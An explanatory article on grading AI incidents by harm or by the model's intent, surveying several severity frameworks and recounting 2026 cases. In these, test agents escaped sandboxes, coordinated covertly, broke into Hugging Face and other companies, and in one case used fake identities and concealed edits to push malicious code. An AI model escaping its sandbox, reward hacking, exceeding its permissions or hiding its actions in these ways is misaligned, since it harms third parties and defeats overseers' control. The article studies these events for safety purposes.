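# Classifying AI incidents by their consequences or by the model's intent

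## What an AI incident is and two ways to grade one

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or contributes to harm. People can grade its seriousness by its consequences or by what the system seems to have been trying to do, and the two grades can differ. In July 2026, models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", but also described the models as "hyperfocused" and their aim as "a rather narrow testing goal". A person who broke in the same way, with stolen credentials and previously unknown security holes, would probably have wanted money or secrets, whereas the models, on OpenAI's account, were trying to do well on a test. Grading by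 intent raises the question of whether that aim makes the break-in less serious.

### Agents, tests and sandboxes

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools. Some of the text it produces is commands, which a computer runs, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. In its technical report on the July events, OpenAI lists the tools its research environment gave agents. They include a command line, the programming language Python, a web browser and a software package installer, which are much the same tools that human programmers and intruders use.

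A cybersecurity evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Developers run these tests before release, partly to decide what safeguards a model will need. A common format is capture the flag. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its model a fictional scenario in which secret information (the flag) is stored on another machine in the network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. ExploitGym, the test in the Hugging Face case, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a reported weakness into a working attack. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that the tasks are based on real vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on.

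Publicly released models have protections against misuse. They are trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block dangerous activity. If a model scores badly on a capability test with these protections on, nobody can tell whether it lacked the skill or a safeguard stopped it. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximum capability. Anthropic describes running without such safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

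With the misuse safeguards off, a good deal depends on the sandbox, because the model inside it has instructions to attack something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud" which limit what code a model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world. OpenAI deliberately left an opening in its sandboxes. Some tasks need extra software, so the test machines could fetch packages through an internal server that had its own connection to the internet.

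Current models also write out reasoning before and between their actions. This text, called the chain of thought, is a large part of why people can argue about a model's motive. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized", then noted that it could be risky, then wrote "Yet goal solution." OpenAI classes the agents' hunt for answers online as reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. An older example from OpenAI is a boat-racing game in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

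### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It adopts a working definition based on effects, under which an incident is an event that caused real-world harm or could have caused it. Others define incidents differently, and the choice of definition determines which events people collect, report or investigate.

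An influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial or reputational losses. Because the definition includes development as well as use, an event during testing can qualify.

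The OECD definition requires that the harm happened. Perset and Aranda call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard, and they classify near misses as hazards rather than incidents. In ordinary safety language, a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether because of a safeguard or luck.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, treats both harm and near harm as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. Roughly, a system played a part if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. An early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the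 AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) gives this as an example of behavior that would have caused harm but for other circumstances. The OECD would classify the same event as a hazard.

The database's definition of near harm is also narrower than the everyday meaning of near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count it as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. They also count a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment, provided someone has documented the sequence of events.

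This matters for tests of AI agents. Suppose a model tries to escape its sandbox and the sandbox holds. The attempt is a hazard under the OECD's wording if it could plausibly have led to harm. It is probably not an incident under the database's rules, because a safeguard worked as designed and Atherton and McGregor exclude failures that stay inside testing by default. If the same model escapes and does damage on another company's servers, both definitions cover it.

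The database's term for dangers that have not yet produced an event is "issues", which Paeth and colleagues say are often "incidents waiting to happen". They plan to align the term with the OECD's "hazards", which they expect to become the dominant word. The two categories don't match exactly, because the OECD's hazards include near misses, while the database includes near harm among its incidents.

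The definitions also differ over the word "alleged". Atherton and McGregor record publicly documented allegations without ruling on every factual claim, whereas the OECD's definition covers events that lead to harm. The difference is smaller in practice, because the OECD's monitor takes its events from news coverage that the OECD does not independently verify. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify each event, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. If most of the articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, even if the summary suggested an incident. An entry in either collection is therefore evidence that somebody reported harm, and a reader who wants to know whether the harm occurred has to check the reports.

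*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with several others and finds the same division. Most definitions written for policy depend on harm that has happened, while broader ones include harm that might have happened. The paper also cites a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which includes potential harm but defines an incident as something that "becomes public". That definition would exclude an escape that a company noticed and kept to itself.

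Under these definitions, an AI system's aim doesn't affect whether an event counts as an incident. The OECD includes both intentional and unintentional misuse by people. The database includes accidental, negligent and malicious harm, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave speculative motives out of their descriptions. A model's aim can still affect how bad people think an incident was.

### Four questions behind a severity label

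Severity is how serious someone judges an incident to be, on whatever scale they use. But people use a single label, such as "minor" or "severe", to answer several different questions: how much harm the event did, how much it could have done, who or what is to blame, and what will happen next with this system or others like it. An event can rank high on any one of these and low on the rest.

Even the official forms combine possible and actual harm in a single entry. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 entries for a report, seven of them mandatory. One of the mandatory entries is severity. Its options are hazard and serious hazard, for possible harm, and incident, serious incident and disaster, for actual harm. A near miss that could have killed thousands of people would be a serious hazard and a modest financial loss would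 be an incident, so anyone who reads the options as a ranking will place the financial loss above the near miss.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an early classification scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, combines actual and possible harm differently. Its label "severe" covers, among other cases, events in which a small number of people died or were gravely injured, or almost were, so the label alone doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. A separate field records whether the event was a near miss, but the public record is often too unclear to tell with confidence whether harm occurred. Of 100 incidents in the scheme, annotators marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown.

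*Potential severity* is the harm that an event could credibly have led to, as distinct from the harm it did. The word "credibly" matters because almost any event could have ended in disaster given enough bad luck.

The questions about blame on existing forms are about people. CSETv0 has a field for the "probable level of intent", where an incident counts as deliberate or expected if the system behaved roughly as at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it expected. Annotators labelled 4 of the 100 incidents as deliberate or expected, 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear. The OECD's form has an entry for unintended or wrongful use of the system, and another for how the system relates to the incident, with options such as direct cause, failure to act and human error. It has no entry for the model's aim. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository comes closer to covering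 this because it sorts cases by entity, intentionality and timing, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

The omission hardly matters for most of the systems in these collections, because nobody thinks a faulty translation program meant to offend. It matters more for agents that choose their own steps. Under CSETv0's rules, a break-in that surprised everyone at the company would be an accident, even if the model planned every stage of it. OpenAI's technical report is ambiguous in the same way, calling the models' actions "unintended" and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. The company did not intend the break-in, but that leaves open what the models set out to do. Much of the public confusion over such events comes from mixing up the company's intentions with the model's.

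An incident is also evidence about what may happen next. Paeth and colleagues write that the editors of the AI Incident Database collect incidents to make similar ones less likely. For that purpose, a trivial event can be more informative than one that did serious harm. OpenAI reported that the July events had no impact on its customers' data. In August it also called them a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. These statements are consistent, because the first is about harm done to one group of people and the second is about future risk.

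### Grading by consequences and grading by intent

Consequence-based grading rates an incident's severity by the harm it did or could credibly have done, regardless of the model's aims. Intent-based grading rates severity by what the model knew, intended and concealed.

Which of two incidents is worse can depend on how they are graded. Suppose one driver looks down at a phone for a few seconds, drifts across the road and kills a cyclist, while another steers at a cyclist on purpose and misses. The first case is far worse if judged by the harm done, because only the first cyclist was hurt. The two are about equally bad if judged by the harm that could have followed. The second is worse if judged by intent, and the miss changes little.

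The same choice arises when a model breaks into a company's network. Grading by consequences means asking which servers it reached, what data it took, how much the clean-up cost and how much further it could have gone. Grading by intent means asking whether the model understood that the servers were real, whether it was trying to damage anything and whether it hid what it was doing. If an agent lied to its overseers but achieved nothing, the incident would be rated minor by consequences and serious by intent.

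People who grade the drivers by intent usually do so because the driver who aimed at the cyclist seems both more blameworthy and more likely to try again. With a human, these two reasons tend to apply together, so people seldom need to say which one they are relying on. With an AI model, someone may think it makes no sense to blame software but still want to know what the model was trying to do, because that could help predict what it will do the next time it gets the chance.

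## The 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models they were testing had attacked real organisations. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by breaking out of their sandboxes, Anthropic's and Meta's used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and the British institute gave its agents access on purpose. Some attacks ended in stolen credentials or deleted data, and others failed.

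Most of the public information comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which have an interest in how the events look. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account, and outside investigators read many of OpenAI's records, which provides some check on that information.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The problems at OpenAI began about two months before the break-in. On May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, and it left a note on OpenAI's internal package server asking other agents for it. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but others found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access around that time, but agents kept using the server this way through June.

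On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server offline, and OpenAI's responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. In its public summary, OpenAI says that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or see what the agents' communication meant.

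The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and set up a new message board the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside evidence about what followed. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Some that found it declined to join in.

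These numbers are approximate. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and its investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". A small part of the activity was also missing from their data. OpenAI's own review gives one reason why so many agents looked for help. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, about 22% of the total, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

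Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of linked machines. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for outside services. Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents took a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account, and one agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one.

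The agents damaged much less than they took. They altered one private code repository, but the change never reached any released software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. It describes the loss as "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI's list is longer, but it was written six weeks later, and in July Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruders had reached any customer data. Despite the limited damage, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

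Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses language models to pick out suspicious activity. The company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose it was. When its analysts tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The company later released a detailed timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, when the activity ended after the security team cut off network access. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12.

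OpenAI took longer to find out. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert went off about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, eleven days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. OpenAI had software that monitors chains of thought, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

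A separate attack on OpenAI itself set off the alert. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud storage service. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model from the one that led the Hugging Face attack, and they used stolen key material that earlier agents had left behind. At 17:34 UTC one agent captured the flag for its challenge, and three minutes later OpenAI's staff began shutting the tests down.

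The responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and started a full rebuild of the cluster. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the break-in. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

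In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI reported that during the attack, agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider damage to those services.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it notified the three affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

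The search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August among transcripts it was collecting for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing and found no other case as serious. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Unlike in the OpenAI case, each run involved a single agent with no contact with others and lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

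**Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and in the process it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package probably reached no ordinary users. However, one company's scanner leaked credentials that the model used to break into the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

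Claude Opus 4.7's exercise involved a fictional company whose name was nearly identical to that of a real one. In four separate runs, the model failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then found the real company's web application and attacked it. Across these runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users (it noted 433), read chat histories and deleted a user account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding. Anthropic's July report called this the most serious impact it had identified but did not mention the deletion, which appears in the September assessment.

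An internal research model was working on its exercise as intended until the target machine shut down, as scheduled, after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It downloaded files and installed a script that let it control a machine remotely. Eventually it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack without any person or safeguard intervening. However, when Anthropic reran the session from that point, the model usually continued the attack.

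In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command to do so failed, again because of a misconfiguration. It tried seven more times during the session. Between attempts, it entered an outside party's machine and gained administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

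### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its incident from July 25 to 28, after OpenAI's announcement and while Anthropic was still reviewing its records. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools. None of the agents tried to break out of its sandbox.

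In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond what AISI had allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Roughly a fifth of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent of each other.

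That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. In a separate case, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

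As in several of the other incidents, faulty tasks may have contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so faulty tasks can be only part of the explanation.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code on GitHub, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The project's maintainer had refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some of the actions had a limited effect "in contained circumstances". Later work by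 Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Meta, Google and other searches

On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta identified the model as Muse Spark and attributed the error to Irregular, the testing company that also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

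The extent of the damage is less clear. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model altered the other company's internal systems. That page is weak evidence of this because it is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

Google confirmed break-ins too. The Indian Express covered them in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

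METR (2026), which also runs its own tests, said on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

### Table of events

The table covers the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described in their own reports. It lists the attack on OpenAI's network separately from the one on Hugging Face because the two attacks did different damage and ended differently.

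| Incident | Action | Actual harm | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (OpenAI models) | About 700 agents took part in a break-in to production servers | Theft of credentials, four private code repositories and some user data; machines needed rebuilding | Hugging Face cut off network access, and activity ended on July 13 |
| OpenAI's own network, May to July 2026 | Agents took control of a package server and later a research cluster | A server outage; exposure of 956 stored secrets; the cluster needed rebuilding | OpenAI shut down the tests after an alert on July 19 |
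| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | 15 outside systems ran the package; theft of one company's credentials and unauthorised access to its data | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; the session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Attacked a real company in four runs | Bulk copying of user data; deletion of a user account | In the most aggressive run, the company's server stopped responding |
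| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Broke into systems unrelated to the test | Copying of files; installation of a remote-control script | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), January 2026 | Gained administrator access to an outside party's system | Theft of credentials; changed settings; exposure of one person's information | The model used up its token allowance |
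| AISI test, July 2026 (mostly Mythos 5) | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project | No known real-world harm | A maintainer refused the code; AISI stopped all runs within an hour of an alert |

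## Grading by the harm done

A harm scale ranks incidents by severity, so that people can compare the theft of one company's credentials with a car crash or a biased hiring tool. Its designers must decide which kinds of harm to count and how severe each kind must be to reach each level.

### CSET's categories and the MIT scale

Many of the categories in use come from CSET, the Georgetown University center that created the CSETv0 scheme. Its second scheme, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, defines AI harm by four elements: someone or something that experienced the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. The definition does not include the system's aim. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists common categories, including physical harm, financial loss, bias and privacy violations, and lets users add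 others. It also separates tangible harm from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or has no physical effect.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a scale that adds measurable criteria to CSET's categories. It became part of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates entries in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, gives these criteria, slightly shortened here:

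| Kind of harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | At most minor injuries | Worse injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to human survival |
| Infrastructure | At most brief local disruption | Longer or wider local disruption | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
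| Property; financial loss (two separate ratings) | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Environment | At most minor, reversible damage | Damage that is at least partly reversible | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Ecosystem collapse | Continental or global devastation |
| Toxic or malicious content | At most moderately offensive | Highly offensive, or misinformation affecting thousands | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks, mass radicalization | Societal breakdown |
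| Differential treatment | At most noticeable bias | Clear or systemic discrimination | Widespread or institutional discrimination | Systemic oppression | Oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | At most limited restrictions | Serious restrictions on thousands | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Global loss of rights |
| Democratic norms | At most minor violations | Election interference | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global collapse of democracy |
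| Privacy | At most a contained breach of basic data | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people | Global loss of privacy |

MIT FutureTech used the scale in a survey of experts, who had to choose the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. The money bands have a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

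Each incident in the tracker has three ratings for each kind of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) explain in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that the direct rating covers harm from the incident itself, the indirect rating covers secondary harm, and the inferred rating covers harm the rater infers from the details. If a faulty AI system wiped a hospital's records, the lost records would be direct harm and a delayed operation would be indirect harm. A rater might also infer injuries that no news story mentioned. Most ratings are low. Of 1,498 incidents in a June 2026 export, 1,166 had a 1 for direct financial harm and ten had a 5.

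A language model rates the harms. In Mylius's version, it first summarised the news reports and listed the harms, then rated each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the reports had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, a large difference on a five-point scale. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current *Harm Taxonomy*, the tool's ratings now agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other.

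### Apollo Research's degrees of lost control

The MIT scale rates how bad a harm was but not how hard it was to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider both in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They place events by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence includes how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions by the AI system and to stop what it has already started. If an AI system helped to release a virus, people might switch the system off within minutes and still face an epidemic.

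The playbook has three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that do some harm or cause inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence when setting the boundaries. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to put a cost on. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least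 $1 billion in losses. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, and the other four described extinction.

Their graph converts cost into a score with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). A $1 million loss scores about 41, the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and a $550 trillion loss scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. Because they used the same estimate for both dimensions, the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop. They leave such cases to future research.

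Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, partly because none of the concrete scenarios they found was that minor. This is thin evidence, since people who write scenarios about losing control of AI tend to write about disasters. Their examples of deviation are a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They accept that some deviations may be early signs of more serious incidents.

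In the playbook, something has to go wrong inside the AI system to set off a loss of control. This could be misalignment, which Stix and colleagues define as goals, and therefore actions, that depart from what people intended. It could also be what they call a pure malfunction, in which a system fails without any such goal. For example, some early GPT models, when asked about one very rare string of text, explained the word "distribute" instead. Either misalignment or a malfunction could cause a disaster if the system had enough capability and access, and a grade based on the outcome would be the same in both cases.

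### Scores for four of the 2026 incidents

The scores in this table are this text's own and do not come from MIT or Apollo Research. They cover only harm that happened.

| Incident | Privacy | Financial loss | Every other kind | Highest MIT level | Apollo degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI models) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Deviation |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Deviation |
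| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 | Deviation |
| AISI test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Deviation |

For Hugging Face, the score depends on the cost of the clean-up, which was almost certainly more than $10,000 given the rebuilt machines and outside specialists. If it was more than $1 million, the score should be 3. This rating is inferred because Hugging Face's disclosure gave no figure. The disclosure doesn't mention an outage either, so infrastructure stays at 1. Privacy also gets a 1 because the stolen data seems to have been mostly test material. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmarks. If any of them held personal records, privacy would be a 2.

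The score also depends on whose losses count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as a harmed party alongside Hugging Face. Adding the cost of OpenAI's rebuilding and paused training would probably raise the total above $1 million and the score to 3.

The Mythos 5 case is hard to grade. The only known damage was at the security company whose database the model entered, and replacing credentials and checking the database could cost either more or less than $10,000.

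The Opus 4.7 incident fits the criteria best. The model counted 433 stolen email addresses, so the incident scores 2 for privacy, as a breach of identifiable data affecting fewer than 1,000 people. The deleted account and the unresponsive server may also have caused a financial loss, but a small one would not change the result.

AISI found no real-world harm, so its case gets a 1 throughout. The MIT scale has no lower level for incidents with no reported harm, which it counts as "negligible". The score leaves out what might have happened if the maintainer had approved the malicious code.

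All four count as deviations under Apollo's scheme because even generous estimates of their cost fall far below $1.4 billion. Their persistence is less clear. Stix and colleagues describe deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost, which fits the AISI test, where staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The Hugging Face case fits less well because OpenAI's first attempt to cut off its agents' internet access failed within days.

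Graded by harm, the Opus 4.7 incident is at least as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. But Anthropic is "most concerned" by Mythos 5, because the model went to great lengths to publish its malicious package despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A grade based only on harm cannot reflect that concern.

### The case for grading by harm

People can often establish that harm happened without knowing anything about a model's reasoning. A company can check which accounts are missing and how many users lost data. CSET similarly says that tangible harm is easier to detect and gives more consistent data.

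Grading by harm also makes it possible to compare incidents with very different causes. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 incidents to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm, three intentional (such as misuse) and three unintentional (such as AI failures). Hoffmann found intent hard to judge even for human developers and users, because many cases involve negligence or reckless disregard and fall between accidental and deliberate. An outsider would need to know how decisions were made inside the company to settle such cases. Hoffmann therefore treats doubtful cases as unintentional, an assumption that a scale rating only harm doesn't need.

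In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) considered 27 possible factors for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They left out intent because, they argued, the decision doesn't require it and responders can rarely determine it early. They point to the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

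Much of the damage to victims is the same whatever the motive. A company that loses its users' data has to warn them and replace its credentials, whether the intruder wanted money or a test score. Motive can affect what happens next, since a criminal might sell the data, but a sale would be further harm, which the scale can include.

These arguments are strongest for deaths, money and numbers of people affected. They are weaker for categories such as discrimination, where a rater has to decide whether bias is "noticeable" or "clear". Mylius found that the language model's ratings differed from human ratings more often in these categories. A harm score is also of limited use for prevention, which requires a separate record of the cause. As Hoffmann notes, better security may reduce misuse, but it does not prevent harm from a system that works as designed and is deployed in the wrong setting.

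### Small harms that add up

Suppose an AI billing system overcharges a million customers by $50 each. The total loss of $50 million is a 3 on the MIT scale if the overcharges count as one event, but each overcharge is a 1 if they count as separate events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale rates individual incidents and so misses harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI.

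Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3, while the whole set would rate 4 or 5. In another of their examples, OpenAI found that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Individual incidents are hard even to identify in this case, because nobody can tell from one conversation whether the person would have been just as ill without the chatbot.

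One proposed fix is to rate related incidents together. Gomez and colleagues built a framework that groups incidents if they share a root cause and happen within a set period. EU rules for financial firms already require something similar for computer failures. When the researchers tried the framework on ten incidents, grouping allowed both the Grok images and the chatbot cases to reach "escalate", the strongest response. But this result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgment. Reaching "escalate" on severity requires a level 4, and the paper reports that neither case scored above 3 in any category under the scale's numerical criteria.

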